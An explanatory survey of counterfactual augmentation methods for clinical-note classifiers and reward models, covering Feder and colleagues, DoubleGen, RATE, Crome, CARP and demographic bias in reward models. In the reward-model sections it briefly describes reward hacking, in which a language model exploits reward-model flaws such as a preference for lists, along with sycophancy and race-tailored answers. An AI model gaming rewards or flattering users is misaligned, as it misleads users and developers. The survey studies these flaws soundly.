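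In their causal graph, the illness shapes the text, as a film reviewer's opinion shapes the review. They assume that the content, meaning everything a note conveys about the illness regardless of who wrote it, can always be recovered from the note. Under this assumption, they prove that one classifier has the same accuracy however a hospital assigns patients to staff, and that no other classifier has higher worst-case accuracy. It is the best classifier for an imaginary hospital where every caregiver is equally likely to treat every condition. A model can be trained for that hospital by averaging the loss over every caregiver's version of each note, keeping the note's original label.

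### How imitation can invent facts

Suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings, while a colleague rarely mentions blood pressure. Most of the first doctor's notes will contain high readings, and a model that learns the doctor's style only from those notes may treat the readings as part of the style rather than a fact about the patients. When it rewrites one of the colleague's notes in that style, it may add a high reading for a patient whose blood pressure is normal.

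Feder and colleagues therefore give the generator auxiliary data M about each patient, such as medication, laboratory results and vital signs. Given the patient's real blood pressure, the generator can write what the first doctor would have written about them. The classifier doesn't need these records after training.

For the collection of notes as a whole, the correction is a formula:

$$P(X(a)) = \int P(X\mid A=a,\,M=m)\;P(M=m)\;dm$$

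Suppose 80% of the first doctor's patients have high blood pressure, compared with 30% of all patients. A generator that copies this doctor's notes will report high blood pressure in 80% of cases. The formula instead separates the doctor's notes on patients with high blood pressure from those on patients with normal blood pressure, then weights the two groups 30% and 70% to match the full patient population.

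This works only under two assumptions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what any given caregiver would write about them. If a ward sends confused patients to a senior doctor and the records do not mention confusion, the generator will treat remarks about confusion as part of that doctor's style. The second is overlap, which means that every caregiver sometimes treats every kind of patient that the records distinguish.

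Where overlap holds, a developer can compare the generated notes with the target caregiver's real notes on patients with similar records. The comparison needs a measure that is sensitive to style, because *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style* (2026) found that standard measures of text similarity could not reliably distinguish summaries that different clinicians had written about the same patient.

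### Borrowing the change from a similar patient

In their main hospital experiments, Feder and colleagues worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent notes, and did not generate any text. They adapted difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing how two groups change over time. Here the change is between a progress note, which staff write during a patient's stay, and the discharge summary, which they write at the end.

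1. Choose a patient i whose last progress note and discharge summary came from the same caregiver.
2. Find a patient j with the same condition, similar medication and laboratory results, and the same caregiver for the progress note, but a discharge summary by caregiver a.
3. Subtract the embedding of j's progress note from the embedding of j's discharge summary.
4. Add the difference to the embedding of i's progress note.

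$$\hat x_i(a) = x_i^{\text{pre}} + \big(x_j - x_j^{\text{pre}}\big)$$

In a made-up embedding of two numbers, the first reflects how ill the patient is and the second how tersely the caregiver writes. Patient j's progress note is (0.5, 0.2) and the discharge summary is (0.4, 0.9), a change of (−0.1, 0.7). Adding that change to patient i's progress note, (0.6, 0.2), gives a counterfactual discharge summary of (0.5, 0.9).

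The procedure assumes a constant effect, meaning that the change from the first note to the second depends only on the new caregiver and the recorded data. The calculation does not use patient i's real discharge summary, so everything that happened between the two notes comes from patient j. If j had a fall before going home and the fall is not in the records, traces of it will end up in i's counterfactual. Keeping the label is reasonable because the patients are matched on the condition.

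The second procedure prompts a language model to rewrite the original note in the target caregiver's style, using several of that caregiver's notes about patients with similar records as examples. This needs no earlier note, and it starts from the text that should change. Choosing similar patients also limits the harm when the model copies a fact from an example by mistake, because the fact is more likely to be true of the original patient.

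### Augmentation or reweighting

A developer can also break the link between caregiver and condition without a generator, by giving more weight to the notes that go against it. Feder and colleagues took this alternative from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. The weight of each note is

$$w = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(A=a)}{P(Y=y,\,A=a)}$$

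Suppose there are 1,000 notes, two caregivers and two equally common conditions, and each caregiver mostly treats a different one. If 90% of the notes fit this pattern, each of those 900 gets a weight of 0.56 and each of the other 100 gets a weight of 5. The two groups then count equally, and the caregiver no longer predicts the condition. If 99% fit the pattern, the ten exceptions each get a weight of 50 and together make up half the total training weight.

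Both methods aim at the same imaginary hospital, and with unlimited data reweighting finds the same best classifier. They differ in what limits them when data are scarce. For reweighting, Feder and colleagues adapt an existing bound on a classifier's error rate at that hospital. Without a smaller term, it is

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{weighted training error} + \sqrt{\frac{2D\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

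Here N is the number of notes, and the bound fails with a probability of at most δ. D measures how strongly caregiver and condition depend on each other. In the standard theory of reweighting it is the average squared weight, which is 1 if they are independent, 2.8 in the 90% example and 25 in the 99% example. Moving from 90% to 99% therefore means that reweighting needs about nine times as many notes for the same guarantee. (The formula for D in the paper has the two distributions the other way round. It could never exceed 2 in this example, so it would hide the problem.)

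For augmentation with K caregivers, D disappears and the generator's error takes its place:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{augmented training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} d\big(\hat P_a,\,P_a\big) + \lambda$$

The distance d compares the notes generated for caregiver a with the notes that a would have written about all the patients. N counts only the original notes, so generating eight versions of each does not increase it. More original notes shrink the square root, but they shrink the last two terms only if they also improve the generator.

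The leftover term λ is necessary because d compares the notes but not their labels. A generator that shuffled perfect notes among the patients would have a distance of zero, although many notes would carry the wrong diagnosis. The main text and the appendix define λ differently. In the version proved in the appendix, λ is the error rate of the best classifier on the generated notes plus its error rate on the true counterfactuals. Even with a perfect generator, this sum is above zero if the best classifier makes mistakes. But a simpler argument in the same proof covers that case and shows that both d and λ can be dropped.

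Harmless flaws in the generated notes can also make the bound loose. If every generated note contained one phrase that no doctor uses, d would be at its maximum, even if the classifier ignored the phrase. The bound also assumes that the generator was fixed in advance, but Feder and colleagues built theirs from the same notes.

### Results on hospital notes

Feder and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of over 2 million notes by about 3,500 staff at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The main task was to find mentions of medical conditions, and the test notes came from i2b2, a 2010 research competition. Compared with ordinary training of PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, their method raised precision (the share of the model's findings that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of true mentions that the model found) by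 more than 8. Reweighting and invariance penalties helped less. The method brought no gain on further notes from MIMIC-III, as expected if it removes a clue that works only in that collection.

Some of the test notes probably came from the training hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, although the paper presents the test as one on an unseen hospital. The paper lists the sources of the competition data as Partners HealthCare, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. But the organisers' call for participants, i2b2/VA's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010), lists Partners, Pittsburgh and Beth Israel, as does n2c2's *Data Sets*, the official list of the competition's data. According to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, the version now available excludes the Pittsburgh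 notes, which would leave only Partners and Beth Israel. The methods all faced the same test, so their ranking is still informative, but the gains of 7 and 8 points do not cleanly measure performance at a new hospital.

Two other tasks support the ranking. In one, the model divided notes into sections without seeing the headings, and the new method again did best on private notes from elsewhere. In the other, the model looked for personal details that remained in test notes from Partners after names, addresses and similar identifiers were removed. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ordinary training reached 66.9, reweighting 70.0 and the new method 71.9. Adding rewrites without matching gave 66.5, slightly below ordinary training.

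### Restaurant reviews and a simulation

To control the correlation, Feder and colleagues used 1,755 short restaurant reviews. The label was whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5, and the attribute was whether the review mentioned the food. They selected reviews so that the label and attribute had a correlation of 0.72. GPT-4 then rewrote each review to show what a more or less concise reviewer would have written, using a second review with the same food and overall ratings but the opposite attribute value.

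| Training method | Reviews added | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, induced correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 0 | 84% | 68% |
| Rewrites with a random partner | 1,000 | 80% | 62% |
| Rewrites with a partner of equal ratings | 926 | 84% | 70% |
| Same, and the partner differs in mentioning food | 2,537 | 84% | 75% |

Naive augmentation, which uses random partners, hurt accuracy on both data sets. A random partner review may be negative about the restaurant, and its opinion can enter the rewrite along with its style while the old label stays. The last two rows differ both in whether the rewrite targets the attribute, which is the point of the method, and in the number of added reviews, so the 5-point difference between them may partly reflect the larger training set.

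Feder and colleagues used a simulation to test how good the counterfactuals need to be. Each example had 10 numbers that depended on the label and 300 that depended on an attribute with eight possible values. A perfect counterfactual moves the 300 numbers all the way from the average for the old value to the average for the new one. They made the generator move the numbers only part of the way, which is a form of leakage. With 600 training examples, augmentation generally remained better than reweighting even when the numbers moved only about a fifth of the way.

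When the correlation was strong, the accuracy of augmentation with flawed counterfactuals levelled off as the training set grew, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook augmentation with the generator that moved 20% of the way. The bounds predict this, because more data reduces the error caused by large weights but does not correct a faulty generator. The best accuracy in this experiment was 84.9%, with about 2,000 examples and a generator that moved 30% of the way, compared with 93.4% for a classifier given only the 10 relevant numbers.

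### What a rewritten note leaves out

In that simulation, the 10 numbers that carried the content were always preserved, but real rewrites are more likely to lose content. Feder and colleagues illustrate theirs with an invented patient, a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension who arrives with fever, cough and shortness of breath. In the version by a doctor with a plainer style, he is "a middle-aged man" with a fever and a cough. The note no longer mentions hypertension, and shortness of breath appears only in the instructions for an inhaler. If the label were "hypertension", training on the rewrite would teach the classifier to predict hypertension from a note that never mentions it.

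In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured such losses on MIMIC-III notes. They tested a reduced version of the method that gives a language model no matched notes and asks it to change only the writing style. Three trained nurses marked the critical information in 26 discharge summaries and their rewrites. The rewrites kept 69% of the medical concepts and added new ones equal to 39% of the original number. The language models had only 1 or 3 billion parameters, and the larger one preserved more, so stronger models would probably lose less.

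Their remedy is to have a small medical model list the diagnoses, symptoms, drugs and measurements in the note, and to tell the language model to preserve them. This raised the share of concepts kept to 79% and halved the additions to 20%. A simple bound explains why the small model can be imperfect. If it finds a share r of the critical terms, and the language model alters a listed term with probability ε and an unlisted one with probability p, the expected share of altered terms is at most

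$$r\,\varepsilon + (1-r)\,p$$

With r = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.4, this is 16%, compared with 40% without the list. The remedy protects only what the small model recognises as a medical term. In one example, the rewrite omitted a sentence that the nurses considered critical but named no symptom, drug or disease. Work on reward models instead tries to cancel the errors that rewriting introduces.

Losing facts had mixed effects on the final classifiers. With BERT, training on the style-only rewrites improved predictions of readmission, death in hospital and length of stay. With Qwen-3, a newer language model, it raised accuracy on readmission from 52.6% to 55.2% but worsened predictions of length of stay. Rewrites with the protected list gave the best average result on all three tasks with both models, including 59.9% for readmission with Qwen-3. Many of these differences are no larger than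 the reported margins of error.

### Correcting the generator for confounding

Matching deals with confounding one patient at a time. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) instead changes the loss used to train a generator. It describes a hospital that gives a scarce new treatment to its sickest patients first. A generator trained only on the treated patients' records will make the treatment look worse than it would if everyone received it.

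One of their experiments asks what the portraits in CelebA would look like if everyone smiled. Women make up 65% of the smiling faces but 58% of all the faces, so a generator trained only on smiling faces draws too many women. There are two standard corrections:

- Weighting gives each smiling face the inverse of the probability that a person with the same recorded characteristics smiles. By the published shares, about 54% of the women and 40% of the men smile, so a smiling man should count about a third more than a smiling woman. This restores the 58%.
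- An outcome model learns to draw a smiling face from a person's characteristics, then does so for everyone, including the people who did not smile.

DoubleGen combines them. With m for the recorded characteristics, x for a real picture, x̂ for one that the outcome model draws from m, w for the weight and ℓ for the generator's ordinary loss, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf{1}(a_i=a)\,w(m_i)\,\big\{\ell(x_i)-\ell(\hat x_i)\big\}+\ell(\hat x_i)\Big]$$

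The factor **1**(aᵢ = a) is 1 for smiling faces and 0 for the rest. If the outcome model is right, real and drawn smiling faces have the same average loss, so the part in curly brackets averages to zero whatever the weights are. The last term then covers the whole population. If the weights are right, the weighted smiling faces represent the whole population, so the two x̂ terms cancel on average and leave the weighted real pictures. Either model can therefore be wrong as long as the other is right. If both are slightly wrong, the additional error depends on the product of their errors, which is smaller than either.

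The test measured the distance between the generated faces and the target, on a scale where ignoring the confounding scores 1. DoubleGen scored 0.86, hardly better than the outcome model alone (0.87) or weighting alone (0.88). Its advantage appeared when Luedtke and Fukumizu deliberately trained the outcome model on too many dark-haired people. The outcome model alone then scored 1.90, while DoubleGen stayed at 0.86. With both models wrong, DoubleGen scored 1.01, no better than ignoring the confounding. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on Amazon reviews with a simulated intervention. The uncorrected model wrote far too few book reviews, but DoubleGen did not.

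DoubleGen targets a population distribution, so applied to clinical notes it would generate a collection like the one that would exist if caregiver a had written about every patient. These notes would be fresh samples, so they would not show what caregiver a would have written about a particular patient. They could still serve as training data, because Luedtke and Fukumizu explain how to generate a recorded characteristic, such as a diagnosis, together with the text. Generating equal numbers of these notes for each caregiver would make caregiver and diagnosis independent in the generated data, which is also the aim of reweighting. Luedtke and Fukumizu evaluated their generated data directly, not by training a classifier on it, so the benefit to a classifier has yet to be measured.

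A hospital with thousands of caregivers would need a separate correction for each one. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends DoubleGen to attributes with many values, including continuous ones such as drug dose. With such attributes, inverse-probability weights become unstable. If a caregiver sees one in 1,000 patients of some kind, the correct weight is 1,000, but estimating the probability as one in 2,000 doubles it. The paper's method, ADIGen, learns a single weighting function for all the values directly, without estimating small probabilities and dividing by them.

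ADIGen also adds a penalty that favours relationships which stay the same across environments, such as different hospitals. This assumes that some summary of the patient's data and the attribute determines the distribution of outcomes in the same way in every environment. Kim and colleagues prove that the error again depends on the product of the two models' errors, plus an additional error from estimating the penalty. The method has only theoretical support so far, and the guarantee still requires enough overlap to keep the true weights from becoming extreme.

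## Reward models: testing and training with rewritten answers

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people or another model have marked the better one. With r(x, y) as the score for answer y to prompt x, y⁺ as the chosen answer and y⁻ as the rejected one, training usually minimises

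$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability.

The sensitive attribute A here is a feature such as length, tone or formatting, which may be more common in chosen answers without making them better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training collection. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to score answers higher just for being lists, and a language model trained with that reward model may then write lists where prose would be better. Exploiting a reward model's mistakes in this way is called reward hacking.

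### Why one rewrite is not enough

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model favours an attribute, such as length, by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only that attribute. Comparing the average scores of the long and short answers already in the data could mislead a developer, because the long ones may also be more accurate.

GPT-4o also made changes it was not asked to make. For example, it nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. Such changes can affect the score more than the intended one. A short answer about video games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117, and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the increase came from something other than length.

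Reber and colleagues therefore compare the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, which changes the attribute back. Both texts have then been through GPT-4o. Suppose the attribute is worth 1 point, tidying adds 0.5, and an untidy answer without the attribute scores 0:

| Original answer | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
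| Lacks the attribute | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| Has the attribute | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |

The errors of the single comparison happen to cancel when half the answers have the attribute. If 80% have it, the single comparison gives an average of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, while the double comparison still gives 1.

In symbols, Re(y, w) is the rewrite of answer y that gives the attribute the value w. RATE averages these differences:

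$$\text{Has the attribute:}\quad r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

$$\text{Lacks the attribute:}\quad r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues proved that this average is correct under two assumptions. One is that the off-target changes follow the same distribution in both directions, regardless of what the text was like before the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this assumption because typos corrected in the first rewrite stay corrected in the second. The assumption fails if GPT-4o adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, because the measured effect of length then includes the headings' effect on the reward.

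It also fails if the changes accumulate. Suppose each rewrite adds another 0.5 points. An answer with the attribute then scores 0.5 after the first rewrite and 2 after the second, which gives an estimated effect of 1.5. An answer without it scores 1.5 and then 1, which gives an estimate of 0.5. These errors are as large as those of the single comparison, but in the opposite direction.

The other assumption is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the attribute and the content that rewriting leaves unchanged, and one for the features that rewriting may alter. Suppose instead that a reward model adds 1 point for a positive tone in tidy text but only 0.4 in untidy text. RATE compares only tidied texts, so it estimates an effect of 1 even if most of the original answers are untidy.

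The proof shows that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate, but not that they generally do. Reber and colleagues suggest checking the estimate by varying how strongly the attribute correlates with another feature in the test data. The estimate should stay the same, because the reward model hasn't changed.

### Tests with a known answer, and real reward models

They first tested whether a film review scores higher if it starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o made it start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the vowel an effect of −2, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives 0. Across the data set, adding more typos pushed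 both the simple difference in averages and the single-rewrite estimate further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, a sentiment classifier served as the reward model and length was the attribute. Reber and colleagues adjusted a set of about 9,000 film reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As they did this, the comparison of averages changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE remained stable. In this test, then, the first rewrite removed most of the error and the second corrected the rest.

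They then tested leading open reward models. Comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Some of the "length bias" that others have reported may therefore come from the test data. One model, OffsetBias, was designed to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, it improved on length less than the averages suggest, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

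The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### A correct average without a correct counterfactual

RATE does not show how any particular answer would have scored if only its length had been different. Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from the length test. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher by the single comparison and 0.002 higher by the double comparison, but the eight differences from the double comparison range from −0.009 to 0.010. Some of this variation may be real, since a reward model can give a higher score for length in one answer and not in another. Some may come from off-target changes that differed between the two rewrites. The scores for a single answer are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributes.

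The pair may not include anything close to the original. One answer called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup, although the data labelled it negative. It scored 0.100, and its positive rewrite scored 0.102. When GPT-4o was then told to make the tone negative again, it called the soup disappointing, and the score fell to 0.051.

A rewriter that corrects typos fails the reversibility test, and RATE does not fix the rewriter. This flaw is acceptable when measuring an average, but training uses each pair individually. It does little harm if both texts in a pair are tidier than the original. But if one text has lost a fact, as happened with the rewritten clinical notes, a model trained to score the two alike learns to ignore that fact.

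### Training a model to reject the attribute

RATE measures how much an attribute affects the score, but not how much it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per attribute. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed least about lists, because both the models and the judges preferred them.

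For training, they took pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. Further training on these pairs reduced average disagreement to 32.5% and hardly changed the scores on a general benchmark. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

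Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. Before this training, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did. The new pairs always put the attribute in the rejected answer, so they train a model to penalise the attribute rather than ignore it. GPT-4o wrote the rejected answers but not the preferred ones, so a reward model could also learn to penalise other features of GPT-4o's writing.

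This approach requires a list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to suggest them. The model describes the features that seem to drive a reward model's choices, and the researchers keep those unrelated to quality. They then write these features into rejected answers in the same way.

### Crome: ties made with irrelevant questions

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the qualities that should count, so nobody has to list the ones that should not. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pair to the training data:

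1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites a good answer to be worse in one of these qualities, or a poor answer to be better in one. The label says which version is better.
3. A program takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attaches an unrelated question to each pair, and labels the two answers as tied.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about go into the training set.

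Suppose Gemini rewrites a clear explanation of why the sky is blue to make it less clear, and the new version is also shorter. This pair teaches the reward model to value clarity, but it could also teach it to value length. The program then attaches both answers to a question about baking bread. Neither answer helps with that question, so clarity no longer makes one better, and the tie label penalises the reward model if it still favours the longer text.

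With Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

It has its minimum of 0.69 at Δ = 0 and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. (The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.)

This reasoning has a gap, because a reward model could learn to ignore length when neither answer fits the question and still favour long answers when both do. The ties work best if length adds the same amount to the score in both cases, which resembles RATE's second assumption. Some tie labels are also doubtful, since an insulting answer is worse than a polite one even if both are off the subject.

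Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also augments the training data, partly with answers to other prompts. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs that each model ranked correctly. All three models are based on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RewardBench is a standard benchmark, and reWordBench alters RewardBench's texts in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code.

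| Method | Data like the training set | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 |

As with many of the earlier methods, accuracy fell slightly on data like the training set and rose elsewhere. However, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, Crome ranked 61.7% of the difficult chat pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% for RRM.

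When the reward models chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%. For harmful requests, Crome chose a harmful answer 39.4% of the time and the ordinary model 42.1%. With only two answers to choose from, both models chose a harmful answer about 32 to 33% of the time. Safety therefore declined with both models as the number of answers grew, but it declined less with Crome.

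The researchers also tried different kinds of ties, all of which gave better results on both benchmarks than the quality pairs alone. Irrelevant questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style. The researchers consider this method sound in theory but note that the rewrite never matches the content perfectly. Irrelevant questions avoid this problem because they leave the answers unchanged.

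The quality pairs still depend on the rewriter. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, Crome's advantage over the ordinary model on reWordBench shrank from 12.7 points to 7.9.

### Recovering the question from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train the reward model without rewriting any answers. They assume that the embedding of an answer is a sum of two parts:

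$$y = f(w) + g(z)$$

Here w is what the prompt asks for, and z is everything about the answer that does not depend on the prompt, such as wordiness or flattery. A decoder is trained to predict the prompt's embedding from the answer's embedding, using four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The four answers reflect the same request but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on what they share.

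The decoder's squared error s is small when an answer clearly reflects its prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss, with a weight k:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r^+-r^-+k\,(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

where r⁺ and s⁺ belong to the chosen answer and r⁻ and s⁻ to the rejected one. Suppose an ordinary reward model would score the chosen answer 1 point higher. If ks is 0.5 lower for the chosen answer, the difference in reward has to grow to 1.5 to give the same loss. If ks is 0.5 higher, a difference of 0.5 is enough. The trained model's reward is thus the ordinary reward minus ks, which favours answers that stick to the request.

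Like RATE, the method relies on unwanted differences averaging out, which again requires an assumption, here that style is independent of the prompt. But people who ask for an essay usually get a long answer, so length can help a decoder guess the prompt.

In a test on 300 answers, the decoder's error was lower for the original than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. The test compared originals with answers that had been rewritten once, so the decoder may partly have detected other traces of the rewriting. It did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, so it cannot replace human judgements of quality.

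The full method, CARP, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8% with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 85.9% for RRM. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it reached 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%. To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues borrowed the idea of double rewriting. They lengthened an answer, shortened it again, and compared the two versions. The ordinary model apparently scored the shorter version higher in only 24.6% of cases, while CARP did so in 48.0%, close to the 50% that would indicate indifference. CARP also scored a relevant answer above one that went off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0%.

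CARP lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% with the smaller one, even though the researchers had switched off the extra term for the most extreme pairs. A good response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which reflects the request less than a compliant answer does. Crome made its largest gains on safety, since its quality pairs can show directly that a refusal is better. CARP could also reward an answer that is relevant but false.

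*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also works on internal representations. It separates the factors that should determine the reward from those that should not, such as length, and filters out the latter.

### Race, gender and dialect

Reward models also respond to demographic attributes. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences in average reward between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested. Group averages alone cannot show whether the attribute caused the differences, so other researchers have changed the attribute directly.

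Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a short statement of identity to the start of answers. One of their reward models was trained on legal advice from Reddit, using votes as the measure of which answers people preferred. It scored an answer that began with "I am a woman" above the same answer without the statement in 98.8% of cases, and above the same answer with "I am a man" in about 90%. Adding the statement only to the worse answer lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 79%.

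The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data scored "I am black" higher than "I am white", while those trained on a collection of machine-written answers tended to do the reverse. The underlying language models differed in their preferences before this training but were alike after it, which suggests that most of the bias came from the preference data.

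To correct this, Kumar and colleagues resampled the attribute by adding three copies of each training pair, with randomly drawn statements in front of the two answers and the original label kept. The statements then had much less effect on accuracy, and performance on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with statements about gender did.

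Dialect is harder to change without changing anything else about the text. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based programs to translate a benchmark from White Mainstream English into African American Language. The 17 reward models they tested were 4 points less accurate on average after translation, and all 17 gave the translated answers lower scores. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, only 6 of the 17 favoured the mainstream version.

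Off-target changes could explain part of this contrast. In the benchmark, the texts in African American Language were the rewrites, and speakers had rated one program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. In the other collection, people had translated African American Language into mainstream English. Most of the reward models thus favoured the originals in both cases. However, the collections also differ in subject matter, and the human-written texts had no prompts, so the comparison does not establish whether off-target changes contributed.

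Demir and colleagues avoided rewriting the answer by changing only the prompt. A reward model scored identical answers 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white person rather than a black person, and also when it described a man rather than a woman. The answer scored higher with the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and with the male prompt in 73.8%.

Such a constant bonus doesn't affect the reinforcement learning they used, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the size of the bonus depended on whom the answer was written for. Answers that a language model had written for a white person gained 0.33 points under the white prompt, while those written for a black person gained 0.15. Half the difference, 0.09 points, is a reward for fitting the answer to the person's race. The equivalent reward for gender was 0.15.

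This reward encourages a language model to answer the two groups differently even when their requests are the same. Every training method Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of these differences during reinforcement learning, but none prevented it.
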